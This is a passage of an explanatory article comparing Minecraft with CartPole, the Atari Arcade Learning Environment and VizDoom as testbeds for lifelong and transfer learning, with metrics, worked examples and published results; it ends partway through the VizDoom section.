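# Minecraft as a testbed for open-world and lifelong learning agents, compared with CartPole, Atari, VizDoom and DeepMind Lab

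## Lifelong learning, transfer and the rules of Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore a world of blocks, gather materials and turn them into tools and buildings. Computer scientists also use it as a testbed, an environment where they train learning agents and measure what the agents have learned. An agent is a program that receives observations from its environment and chooses actions. Older testbeds are simpler. In CartPole, the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. The Arcade Learning Environment offers dozens of Atari 2600 games, while VizDoom and DeepMind Lab put the agent inside three-dimensional rooms and mazes seen in first person.

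A single Minecraft world holds thousands of possible tasks, many of which depend on one another. A player needs wood to make the tool that digs stone, and stone to make the tool that digs iron. This has drawn researchers who study lifelong learning, in which an agent learns a sequence of tasks while keeping and reusing earlier skills. Whether agents in Minecraft do this is a separate question from whether they can finish the game. Answering it requires some reinforcement learning vocabulary and a few of the game's rules.

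### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a new observation and a reward, which is a number. In CartPole, the agent earns a point for every step that the pole stays up. An episode is one run of the environment, from its start state to its end or time limit, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode.

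The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. As Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the model has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a function $T(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The agent's policy, $\pi$, assigns probabilities to actions in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return over an episode of $H$ steps:

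$$V_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

In this basic model the agent sees the whole state, but in a first-person game it sees only what is in front of the player. Two moments can therefore look identical on screen but call for different actions. For example, a player who left a furnace on the far side of a hill should walk back to it, while a player who never built one should start collecting stone. Researchers call this limited view partial observability, and an agent can cope with it only by remembering some of what it saw earlier.

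In ordinary reinforcement learning, a researcher trains and tests an agent on a single task. If the task changes, training usually starts over. In lifelong learning, the agent trains on a series of tasks, one after another, and its final test covers all of them. Multi-task learning also involves many tasks, but the agent can practise all of them throughout training, so forgetting is rarely a problem. Many papers call lifelong learning continual learning. Pan and colleagues treat the two as one subject, but observe that work labelled "lifelong" has mostly stressed adapting quickly to new tasks, while work labelled "continual" has stressed not forgetting old ones.

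A neural network stores its skills in a shared set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training on a later task can overwrite the weights that an earlier task relied on, and the resulting loss of skill is called catastrophic forgetting. Freezing the weights would prevent it, but the network could then learn nothing new. Another simple way to avoid forgetting is to train a separate network for every task and keep them all, but Pan and colleagues rule this out by making limited memory and computing power part of the problem.

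### Measuring transfer and forgetting

The standard measures start from a table of scores. Let $p_{i,j}$ be the agent's score on task $j$, between 0 and 1, after it has trained on tasks 1 to $i$ in order. The score is often a success rate, so 0.6 means that the agent succeeds in 60 per cent of its attempts. With $N$ tasks in the sequence, the last row of the table holds the final scores, and their mean is the average final performance:

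$$A_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_{N,j}$$

Forgetting on task $j$ is the drop from the score just after training on that task to the score at the very end:

$$F_j = p_{j,j} - p_{N,j}$$

A negative forgetting score means that later training improved performance on an old task, an effect known as backward transfer. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of tasks for a simulated robot arm, keeps the negative values. Pan and colleagues set them to zero and report backward transfer separately. The same run can therefore get different forgetting scores under the two methods.

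Transfer is a change in performance on one task caused by experience on another, and the causal part makes it awkward to measure. A high score on task 2 after training on task 1 proves little, since the agent might have done as well without task 1. The researcher needs a comparison agent that learns task 2 from scratch with the same amount of training. Wołczyk and colleagues plot the learning curves of both agents, score against training time, and measure the gap:

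$$FT_i = \frac{AUC_i - AUC_i^b}{1 - AUC_i^b}$$

Here $AUC_i$ is the average score of the agent with earlier training while it learns task $i$, calculated as the area under its curve divided by the length of training. $AUC_i^b$ is the same quantity for the comparison agent. The numerator is the area between the two curves, and the denominator is how far the comparison agent's average fell short of a perfect score. A forward transfer of 1 would mean a perfect score from the first step, 0 means the earlier training made no difference, and a negative value means it slowed the agent's learning. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same form.

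The following numbers are invented, for an agent that learns two tasks in order.

| Invented example | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0 | 0 |
| After training on task 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| After training on task 2 as well | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Average final performance is (0.60 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.70. Forgetting on task 1 is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Forward transfer depends on the learning curves, so suppose the score on task 2 rises linearly from 0.20 to 0.80 during the first half of training and then stays level. The average is 0.50 over the first half and 0.80 over the second, so the $AUC$ is 0.65. The comparison agent's score rises linearly from 0 to 0.80 over the whole period, so its $AUC$ is 0.40. Forward transfer is then (0.65 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.42. Transfer made learning faster, but both agents finish at 0.80, so a researcher who compared only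 their final scores on task 2 would have found no transfer.

Other definitions of transfer give different numbers. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists one for non-robotic environments that divides the change in score on one task during training on another by the best score reached. In the invented example, the score on task 2 rises from 0 to 0.20 while the agent trains on task 1, which gives 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Both figures are correct, but 0.25 measures what the agent can do on task 2 before practising it, and 0.42 measures how fast it learns once it starts.

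Real results show why one measure is not enough. Wołczyk and colleagues ran several methods through twenty robot tasks, in fact ten tasks that the agent met twice, with a million training steps for each. Four of the methods make the point:

| Method | Average final performance | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: keep training, protect nothing | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Elastic weight consolidation: penalise changes to weights that mattered before | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
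| PackNet: reserve and freeze part of the network for each task | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Perfect Memory: keep all past experience and go on training on it | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

With fine-tuning, the agent forgot almost everything but still learned new tasks faster than an agent starting from scratch. With elastic weight consolidation, it forgot little but learned more slowly. PackNet did well on both measures, but it needs to be told how many tasks are coming and which one is current, information an agent wouldn't have in the wild. Perfect Memory's excellent forgetting score is misleading because it averaged only about 0.19 on each task to begin with (the sum of the first two columns), which left very little to forget.

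From experiments on pairs of tasks, Wołczyk and colleagues estimated that an agent that remembered everything useful should reach a forward transfer of about 0.46, but no method came close. Transfer also fell when the same ten tasks were repeated, even though the agent had already learned them all. For fine-tuning, it dropped from 0.32 to 0.08.

The forward transfer formula works poorly when tasks are very easy or very hard. If the comparison agent scores perfectly from the start, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined, so Wołczyk and colleagues left out trivial tasks. If its score is nearly perfect, small differences between the agents have a large effect on the result. For example, a comparison agent averaging 0.90 and an experienced one averaging 0.80 give a transfer of −1. If neither agent ever succeeds, both areas are zero and so is the transfer score. That zero can look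 like evidence that earlier training didn't help, when the task was too hard to show whether it did. Hard Minecraft tasks are prone to this floor effect, in which scores are so close to zero that a test cannot reveal differences.

Definitions of transfer and forgetting are also hard to apply across experiments. When tasks repeat in cycles, each task comes both before and after the others, so *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) does not separate forward from backward transfer. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) argues more broadly that most measures of forgetting suit one kind of setting and can't be used to compare different learning tasks or algorithms.

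### Four proposals for a testbed

A transfer score also depends on the tasks. If they have nothing in common, even an ideal learner has nothing to carry over. Khetarpal, Chandar and colleagues (2018), in *Environments for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, asked what an environment should offer to make lifelong learning possible to study. They reviewed existing simulators, most of them models of house interiors, and ended with four recommendations:

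1. The tasks should come in grades of difficulty. The easiest should need a single skill, and a task at one level should require the agent to solve the level below and combine skills it already has.
2. Researchers should be able to change the scenes easily, by adding or removing objects or enlarging the environment, so that the agent keeps meeting new things.
3. Goals should lie at different distances in time, so that the agent has to plan for the next moment and for much later.
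4. As the agent moves on to harder tasks, the environment should keep giving it old ones, to check whether it has forgotten them.

Khetarpal and colleagues ran no experiments to test these proposals, and they described their list as intuitive and said it needed to be made more precise. The list still connects closely with the measures. Graded tasks give a reason to expect forward transfer, and researchers can fill in the part of the score table that shows forgetting only if the agent returns to old tasks.

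Each simulator that Khetarpal and colleagues examined had shortcomings. House3D drew on more than 45,000 house layouts, but researchers could not make a chosen layout harder, for example by putting an obstacle in the agent's path. VirtualHome came with a collection of household activities broken into small actions, which fits the first recommendation, but it offered no variations of a scene, so it did not meet the second. Khetarpal and colleagues gave Minecraft one sentence, calling it highly complex and suggesting that lifelong learning research might be able to exploit some of its characteristics.

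### Blocks, seeds and ticks

The Swedish company Mojang Studios released the full version of Minecraft in 2011, and it has become the best-selling video game. Its world is a three-dimensional grid of blocks made of dirt, stone, wood, ore and other materials. Players break blocks, collect the resulting items and place blocks elsewhere. The game sets no compulsory goal. In survival mode, a player starts with nothing, needs food, and must fight or avoid the monsters that appear in the dark. A player who dies drops everything and comes back to life at a fixed point in the same world.

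The game generates each world from a number called the world seed. The same seed in the same version of the game produces the same terrain, and a different seed puts the forests, caves and ores somewhere else. Researchers can let an agent memorise the way to the diamonds by always using one seed, or make it search by using a new seed every time. Human speedrunners, who compete to finish the game as fast as possible, show how much knowing the map can help. Their record is 6 minutes 39 seconds on a random seed and 1 minute 29 seconds on a seed fixed in advance, although part of that gap comes from picking a seed with a convenient layout.

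*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) trained agents to find diamonds, setting every episode in a new random world. A new seed changes the map but not the rules, so trees still give wood and stone still requires a pickaxe. Success on unseen seeds therefore shows that a skill works on new maps, but not that learning one task helps with another.

Minecraft runs at twenty ticks per second, and a full day and night lasts 24,000 ticks, or 20 minutes, according to the Minecraft Wiki. Agents with a pixel interface, which see the screen and act through keyboard and mouse commands, may choose an action at every tick, so even simple jobs take many actions. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) point out in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even for an agent already facing the tree. If an agent chose at random and attacked half the time,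 its chance of making 60 attacks in a row on a given try would be $(1/2)^{60}$, less than one in a billion billion. It would almost certainly get no reward to learn from.

Baker and colleagues also timed skilled human players. The median player needed 50 seconds, or about 970 actions, to make a crafting table. Stone tools took 2.3 minutes, or about 2,790 actions, and diamond tools took over 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. Goals in the same world thus range from seconds to a whole game day, which meets the third recommendation.

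### From a log to a diamond

Players carry what they collect in an inventory with limited slots. They turn materials into new items by crafting, which means arranging the ingredients on a small grid in the right pattern. The inventory's two-by-two grid is enough for the simplest recipes. Larger ones need a crafting table, a block that the player must first make and put down. Some materials also need to be heated in a furnace, and many blocks yield nothing useful unless the player breaks them with a good enough tool.

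Together these rules create a dependency chain, a series of steps in which each needs the product of the one before. The best-known chain in research runs from a log to a diamond. Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021) divide it into twelve items and give a reward for each in *NeurIPS 2019 Competition*, which describes the first MineRL contest. The recipes below are from the ordinary game. Some of the quantities also appear in the sample plans of *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (2023) and in a beginner's guide from the gaming site Sportskeeda.

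| Item | How the player gets it |
|---|---|
| Log | Hit a tree, with bare hands if necessary |
| Planks | Craft; one log makes four |
| Sticks | Craft; two planks make four |
| Crafting table | Craft from four planks |
| Wooden pickaxe | Craft at the table from three planks and two sticks |
| Stone | Mine with the wooden pickaxe (it drops as cobblestone) |
| Stone pickaxe | Craft at the table from three cobblestones and two sticks |
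| Furnace | Craft at the table from eight cobblestones |
| Iron ore | Mine with the stone pickaxe |
| Iron ingot | Smelt ore in the furnace, with fuel |
| Iron pickaxe | Craft at the table from three ingots and two sticks |
| Diamond | Mine diamond ore with the iron pickaxe |

The chain requires few materials. Apart from fuel, three logs provide enough wood, since they make twelve planks and the chain uses eleven. The hard parts are doing the steps in the right order and finding diamond ore, which occurs in only a small part of the world. PC Gamer's *Everything you need to know about diamonds in Minecraft* advises using an iron pickaxe or better, and a player who reaches the ore without one gets no diamonds.

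Errors also compound. *VistaWise* (2025), which tests an agent on nine of these steps, notes that failure at any one rules out all the later ones. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of completing each of twelve steps would reach the diamond in only 28 per cent of its attempts (0.9¹²). If only diamonds counted, most weak agents would therefore score zero, so credit for the earlier items helps to distinguish them. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) still measures progress by the same twelve items.

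The chain closely resembles the graded tasks of the first recommendation, and it is only one of many paths. Guss and colleagues count 371 distinct items in the game's hierarchy and estimate that a single player would need several hundred hours to cover them all. But climbing the chain within one episode isn't lifelong learning in itself, because an agent can train on the whole climb as one long task. Nothing in the game sends the agent back to old tasks, so the researcher has to arrange tests of what it has forgotten.

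Items kept between tasks can also be mistaken for transfer of skill. If an agent makes a stone pickaxe in one task and still has it when it starts the next task, mining iron, it will beat an agent that starts without one, even if it has learned nothing. One of the controls researchers need to measure transfer is a world reset, which restores the terrain, position and inventory so that only what the agent has stored internally carries over.

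### The Ender Dragon

The game has no required goal, but its customary ending is the defeat of a boss monster called the Ender Dragon. The dragon lives in a separate dimension, the End, and getting there requires another dependency chain. The player builds a portal of obsidian, a hard black rock, and steps through it into the Nether, an underworld full of lava. Monsters there called blazes drop rods, which the player grinds into powder. Other monsters, called endermen, drop pearls. The player combines powder and a pearl to make an eye of ender, which flies towards the nearest underground stronghold when thrown. The stronghold contains a portal to the End, which opens once each of its twelve frames holds an eye. After the dragon dies, an exit portal appears and the credits roll, and the player can then return to the same world and continue.

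Killing the dragon and obtaining a diamond both involve the early steps of gathering wood, stone and iron, but neither goal requires the other. Players can finish Minecraft without finding a diamond because they can form the obsidian for the first portal by pouring water over lava, rather than mining it with a diamond pickaxe.

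## CartPole and the Arcade Learning Environment

CartPole and the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) are much smaller than Minecraft. Researchers adopted both to compare learning algorithms and later found that a high score in either could greatly overstate an agent's skill.

### Balancing a pole

*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) presented a learning system that balanced a pole hinged to a movable cart. Its only feedback was a failure signal, which came when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of the track. Failure usually followed a long series of pushes, so it was hard to tell which of them had caused it. One part of the system chose the pushes, and the other learned from past failures to judge how well the system was doing at each moment.

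Most researchers now encounter the task as CartPole, part of the software collection that Brockman, Cheung and colleagues put behind a common interface in *OpenAI Gym* (2016). *Gymnasium* (2024) describes the version of this collection that developers still maintain.

Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page gives the rules. At each step the agent receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. All four numbers start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. The agent earns one point per step until the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or the episode reaches 500 steps (200 in an older version). Gymnasium sets the threshold for success at 475 points.

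A very simple policy can do this. It multiplies each of the four numbers by a weight, adds up the results and looks at the sign:

$$\text{push right if } w_1 x + w_2 \dot{x} + w_3 \theta + w_4 \dot{\theta} > 0, \text{ otherwise push left}$$

Here $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ is the pole's angle, and the dots mark their velocities. Suppose the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right and isn't moving, the sum is 0.05 and the agent pushes right, which brings the cart back under the pole. If the pole leans just as far but is swinging left at 0.2 radians per second, the sum is −0.15 and the agent pushes left, which slows the swing before the pole falls to the other side. Suitable weights on position and velocity can keep the cart from drifting off the track.

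Such weights are easy to find, even without learning. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each of three small network designs and ran every network for 20 episodes. Over 3 per cent of the networks with the simplest design, which amounts to the weighted sum above, averaged more than 195 points out of 200 on the older version of CartPole. At that rate, 100 random guesses have a 95 per cent chance of including a solution (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Oller and colleagues called the task trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated algorithms.

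A perfect score on CartPole shows little more than that the agent's code works and that the agent found suitable values for a few parameters. The task doesn't require memory, because the four observed variables describe the whole state, and it doesn't test transfer, because there is only one task. The standard version is mostly useful for catching bugs, though researchers have since made CartPole more demanding by changing its physics without signaling the change to the agent.

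### Atari games as a test of generality

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) uses games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, to test whether one algorithm can handle many different problems. Developers released over 500 games for the console, and made them to entertain people. Bellemare and colleagues wanted problems that AI researchers had not designed themselves, since researchers can easily end up with tests that favour their own methods.

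ALE connects an agent to an emulator, a program that imitates the Atari 2600 console. The agent receives the screen image, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and picks one of 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed. The reward is the change in the game's score. The emulator can produce up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times the speed of normal play.

Few games require 60 decisions a second, so researchers use frame skipping, which repeats each chosen action for several frames. In the original experiments, the agents acted on every fifth frame, or 12 times a second. A single frame can't show which way a ball is moving, so many agents receive the last four frames together, which reduces partial observability.

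Bellemare and colleagues tuned their algorithms on five games and then tested them on 50 others, but a new agent learned each game from scratch. A good average score across the games therefore shows that a learning method works on many different games, but it doesn't show whether skill at one game helps with another.

Averages also require a common scale, since a good score is about 30 in Freeway and several thousand in H.E.R.O. The usual solution sets random play at 0 and a human player at 1:

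$$z = \frac{s - s_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{human}} - s_{\text{random}}}$$

The normalised score depends heavily on the human player. Bellemare and colleagues recorded a beginner who had never played Atari games. In H.E.R.O., one of their learning agents scored 6,459, the beginner 6,087 and random play 712, which gives a normalised score of 1.07. In Seaquest, the same type of agent scored 665, the beginner 156 and random play 108, which gives 11.6. The Seaquest figure is so high mostly because the beginner barely beat random play. Bellemare and colleagues warned that human scores cause problems, partly because people often play without trying to maximise their score.

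ALE became famous through the deep Q-network, or DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015. This neural network estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent stores recent experience in a replay buffer, and the network trains on random samples from it. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes DQN as the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of the games. DQN's standard training run of 200 million frames per game equals about 38 days of non-stop play.

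### Replaying a memorised game

The Atari console had no source of random numbers, and ALE originally began every episode of a game in the same state. The same button presses therefore always produced the same result. An algorithm could exploit this without using the screen to decide anything:

1. Start the game, press buttons at random, and record the presses and the score.
2. Restart and replay the recording up to some point. The game arrives at exactly the same state as before.
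3. Press something different from there on, and keep the new recording if it scores higher.
4. Repeat until time runs out, then replay the best recording.

Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm of this kind, which they named the Brute. It stores the sequences it has tried in a tree and follows the best one so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for improvements. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of its time in 45 of 55 games.

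The remedy was a small change that Machado and colleagues called sticky actions. At every frame, with probability $\varsigma$, the environment ignores the agent's new choice $a$ and repeats the action it executed before:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

They recommended $\varsigma = 0.25$. If a recording contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all 20 take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. An agent that reacts to the screen is affected much less, because it can see the effect of a late action and correct for it. The delays are also short. If the agent chooses an action every four frames, the chance that its new action has not taken effect by the fourth frame is 0.25⁴, or 0.4 per cent.

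The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of training.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

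Without randomness, the Brute beat DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's score changed by at most 11 per cent.

Other remedies were weaker than sticky actions. DeepMind had begun its test episodes with a random number of idle frames, but everything afterward was still deterministic, and methods like the Brute still did well. Replacing some actions with random ones does more harm than sticky actions to agents that don't exploit determinism. In Q\*bert, for example, a single wrong move can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can release the joystick before the character lands near the edge, and the old move will probably have stopped by then.

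### The same game in a different mode

Sticky actions prevent blind replay, but the rules and levels stay the same in every episode, so an agent may still have learned habits that fit only that version of the game. To test for this, Machado and colleagues gave researchers access to the console's original switches for game mode and difficulty. The switches can change how fast objects move, hide things or add new actions. Across 48 games, they offer 414 combinations of mode and difficulty.

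In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN for 50 million frames in the default mode of four games and then tested it in other modes without further training. For comparison, they trained new agents in each of those other modes for 50 million frames.

They also tried training the agent in two stages. It first trained in the default mode with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and a penalty on large weights. Both techniques discourage memorisation. The agent then trained in the new mode for another 50 million frames. The last column shows the result.

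| Game and change | Trained in default mode only | Trained from scratch in new mode | Trained in default mode, then in new mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 32.2 |
| Freeway: buses, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 | 25.4 |
| Breakout: hidden bricks | 43.4 | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| Space Invaders: moving shields | 258.9 | 753.6 | 1,033.5 |
| H.E.R.O.: start at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 | 4,104.6 |
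| H.E.R.O.: start at a later level | 33.9 | 326.1 | 211.0 |

The scores in the first column are all poor. In Freeway the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and going up while avoiding the cars works in every mode. DQN had evidently learned something narrower, because in the mode with buses it scored 0.2, while an agent that repeated the best single action scored 5.0. Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agents every 500,000 frames during training. In the modes with heavier traffic, scores rose at first and later fell as the agents became increasingly specialised in the default mode.

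The scores in the last column are much better. Earlier training gave most agents a useful starting point, even though the policy it produced did not work in the new mode. But these agents had trained for 100 million frames in total across both modes. Agents trained from scratch for 100 million frames in the new mode scored 5,027 in H.E.R.O. from level 5, which is higher than the two-stage agents' score. In the Freeway mode with buses, the agents trained from scratch scored only 7.5, so training in the default mode first worked much better there.

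### Learning one game after another

Modes test transfer between close relatives. Three well-known studies used Atari for the harder problem of learning a series of separate games.

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, prevented forgetting by never changing what the agent had already learned. The agent learns the first game with one network, or column. For the next game, the researchers freeze that column and add a new one with random weights. Each layer of the new column receives signals from the layer below it and from the matching layer of every older column:

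$$h_{k,i} = \max\Big(0,\; W_{k,i}\, h_{k,i-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U_{k,j,i}\, h_{j,i-1}\Big)$$

Here $h_{k,i}$ is the output of layer $i$ in column $k$, $W$ contains the weights inside the new column, $U$ contains the weights on the connections from older columns, and the maximum sets negative values to zero. Training changes only the new column and its incoming connections.

The researchers trained columns on up to three games (Pong, River Raid and Seaquest) and measured how fast the agent learned twelve others. They also tested altered versions of Pong, such as ones with a flipped screen or changed colours. The scores below are average areas under the learning curve, as a percentage of the area for a new network trained only on the target game.

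| Method | Versions of Pong | Different Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| New network | 100 | 100 |
| Earlier network, retrain the last layer only | 35 | 41 |
| Earlier network, retrain everything | 181 | 133 |
| New column beside a frozen random column | 134 | 96 |
| Progressive network, two columns | 209 | 132 |
| Progressive network, four columns | not tested | 141 |

The frozen random column serves as a control. It gives the agent a bigger network without any earlier learning, which separates the effect of size from the effect of experience. It brought no benefit with different Atari games, which suggests that the progressive network's gain there came from what the older columns had learned. With versions of Pong, the larger network alone accounted for part of the gain.

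Transfer between different games was modest. It was positive in eight of the twelve games, but the median for two columns was only 112 per cent, so a few games with large gains pulled up the mean. The averages also cover only the best three of 25 runs for each method, so they reflect good results rather than typical ones. Retraining everything did about as well as two columns, although it overwrites the old skill. Progressive networks keep every skill, but they grow with each new game, and someone has to tell the agent which column to use.

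Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, instead kept one network and made its important weights hard to change. This is elastic weight consolidation, the method that forgot little but learned slowly in the robot-arm tests. After task A, training on task B minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2$$

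The first term is the error on task B. The second is a penalty for moving each weight $\theta_i$ away from its value after task A, $\theta^*_{A,i}$. $F_i$ estimates how much that weight mattered for task A, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight by 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.25 if $F_i$ is 10, but only 0.0125 if $F_i$ is 0.1. Training on task B therefore mostly changes weights that mattered little for task A.

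Each experiment used ten games, drawn at random from those that DQN already played at human level or better, so none was too hard for the agent to learn. The agent played the games in random order and returned to them several times. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it on all ten at regular intervals, normalising each score to human play and capping it at 1, so the highest possible total was 10. With ordinary training, the agent never learned more than one game and its total stayed below 1, but with the penalty it learned several.

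Besides the penalty, the agent had a separate replay buffer and a few reserved weights for each game, and a component that identified the current game. Telling the agent which game it was playing improved the total only modestly. The total measures how many games the agent can play well, so it can't show whether learning one game sped up the next. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found the same trade-off on image tasks, though learning slowed only slightly.

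A third study found a problem separate from forgetting. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, through a repeating series of five or ten Atari games. The agent played each game for 20 million frames at a time before moving to the next, and kept its weights and replay buffer. In the ten-game series, it visited each game five times over a billion frames.

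In most games, the agent learned more slowly each time it returned, usually finished with a lower score, and in some cases eventually stopped improving. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, meaning loss of the ability to learn. Forgetting alone doesn't explain it, because an agent that had only forgotten a game would at worst have to relearn it from scratch and would reach its old level again.

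Abbas and colleagues traced the problem to units in the network that output zero. Such a unit doesn't affect the result, so training doesn't change its incoming weights. As more units began to output zero, the weights changed less, even though the agent's errors were still large. One effective remedy was to pair each unit with another that is active when the first outputs zero.

Some of these experiments took 50 days and two billion frames, so the main results average only five runs. Abbas and colleagues described them as a demonstration that such failures can happen, not that they always will. The size of the change between tasks also seems to matter. When the agent cycled through modes of a single game, it clearly lost plasticity in Breakout, but in Freeway it recovered faster when it returned to a mode and beat its earlier scores.

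### Atari in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use this cycling design, often with smaller games. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) runs agents through four miniature Atari games 20 times, for 1.2 billion steps in total, and then through eight other arcade games. Its modified training method preserved agents' ability to learn and earned more reward than standard methods. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines miniature games with the full versions of Space Invaders and Freeway. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) applies the design outside Atari, to a series of tasks that progresses from finding a route to unlocking doors with keys, and measures how quickly agents recover old skills when they return to earlier tasks.

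*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that sudden switches between tasks are artificial, and shows that networks can keep their ability to learn when tasks change gradually. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which several agents learn together, found a much smaller loss of plasticity than earlier work, even after more than 10 billion steps. It suggests this is because each task had its own output layer. Atari results on plasticity may therefore depend a good deal on how abruptly the games change and how the network is built.

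CartPole and ALE have also been used to test whether a language model can read and write the weights of small networks. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights as plain text. Four of the networks played Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory, and the model named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It also wrote new networks for five environments, including CartPole, without any training or feedback. In four of the five, its networks beat agents trained for 100,000 steps with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. That is a short run, since Kundu trained the finished agents for at least 5 million steps.

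All the networks that the model wrote without feedback were textbook controllers. For Atari, it also mattered that researchers had already published which byte of memory holds each object's position. A high score in a well-known environment can now come from published knowledge about it, without any learning in the environment.

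## First-person environments built on shooter games: VizDoom and DeepMind Lab

In many Atari games, one screen shows the whole playing field. In 2016 two research teams released VizDoom and DeepMind Lab, three-dimensional environments in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. Because of this partial observability, the agent has to remember what is out of view.

VizDoom and DeepMind Lab adapt existing shooter games, so their developers did not have to build a world from scratch. VizDoom runs on the engine of Doom (1993), and DeepMind Lab runs on the engine of Quake III Arena (1999).

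### VizDoom

In *ViZDoom*, Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016) argued that Atari games look nothing like the view from a mobile robot, and that the best algorithms already outscored people on average. They compared seven shooter games before choosing Doom. Its engine is small and draws images without a graphics card, so it runs on a server with no display. At low resolution, it produces nearly 7,000 frames per second on one processor core, compared with 35 in normal play.

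The agent receives the screen image. Researchers can also give it a depth image, which shows the distance to each visible point, and a few numbers such as health and ammunition. Automatic labels for the objects on screen were planned but not yet available in 2016.

Each VizDoom task is a scenario made up of a map and a script. The script controls what appears and when, what earns a reward and what ends the episode. In synchronous mode the game waits for each of the agent's decisions, and in asynchronous mode it runs at normal speed, so a slow agent misses frames. In either mode the agent can play or learn by watching a human play. A multiplayer mode supports up to eight humans or programs.

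Synchronous play is deterministic. Determinism let the Brute replay memorised Atari games, but the scenarios in the 2016 experiments placed monsters or items at random, which made determinism harder to exploit.

The basic experiment took place in a single room. A monster stood still somewhere along the far wall, and the agent could step left, step right or shoot. It earned 101 points for killing the monster and lost 5 for each missed shot and 1 for each action. The episode ended when the monster died or after 300 frames. Kempka and colleagues trained a deep Q-network for 600,000 learning steps and varied how many frames it skipped between decisions.

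| Frames skipped | Average score | Standard deviation | Episodes played in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.5 | 74.9 | 6,961 |
| 4 | 82.2 | 9.4 | 104,796 |
| 10 | 80.1 | 10.5 | 171,070 |
| 40 | 56.2 | 39.7 | 308,602 |

Skipping four frames gave the agent much more game time for the same number of learning steps, and training still took about an hour and a half. With 40 skipped frames, the agent could not aim precisely. The agent trained with four skipped frames also did well when it had to choose an action on every frame, scoring 81.3.

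The health-gathering experiment was harder. The agent started at a random point in a maze with an acid floor that steadily drained its health, and it had to collect medikits and avoid vials of poison. It earned one point per tick of the game clock and lost 100 for dying, so surviving the full minute gave 2,100 points, while standing still gave 284. During training, the agent also received 100 points for each medikit and lost 100 for each vial, but these points didn't count towards the final score.

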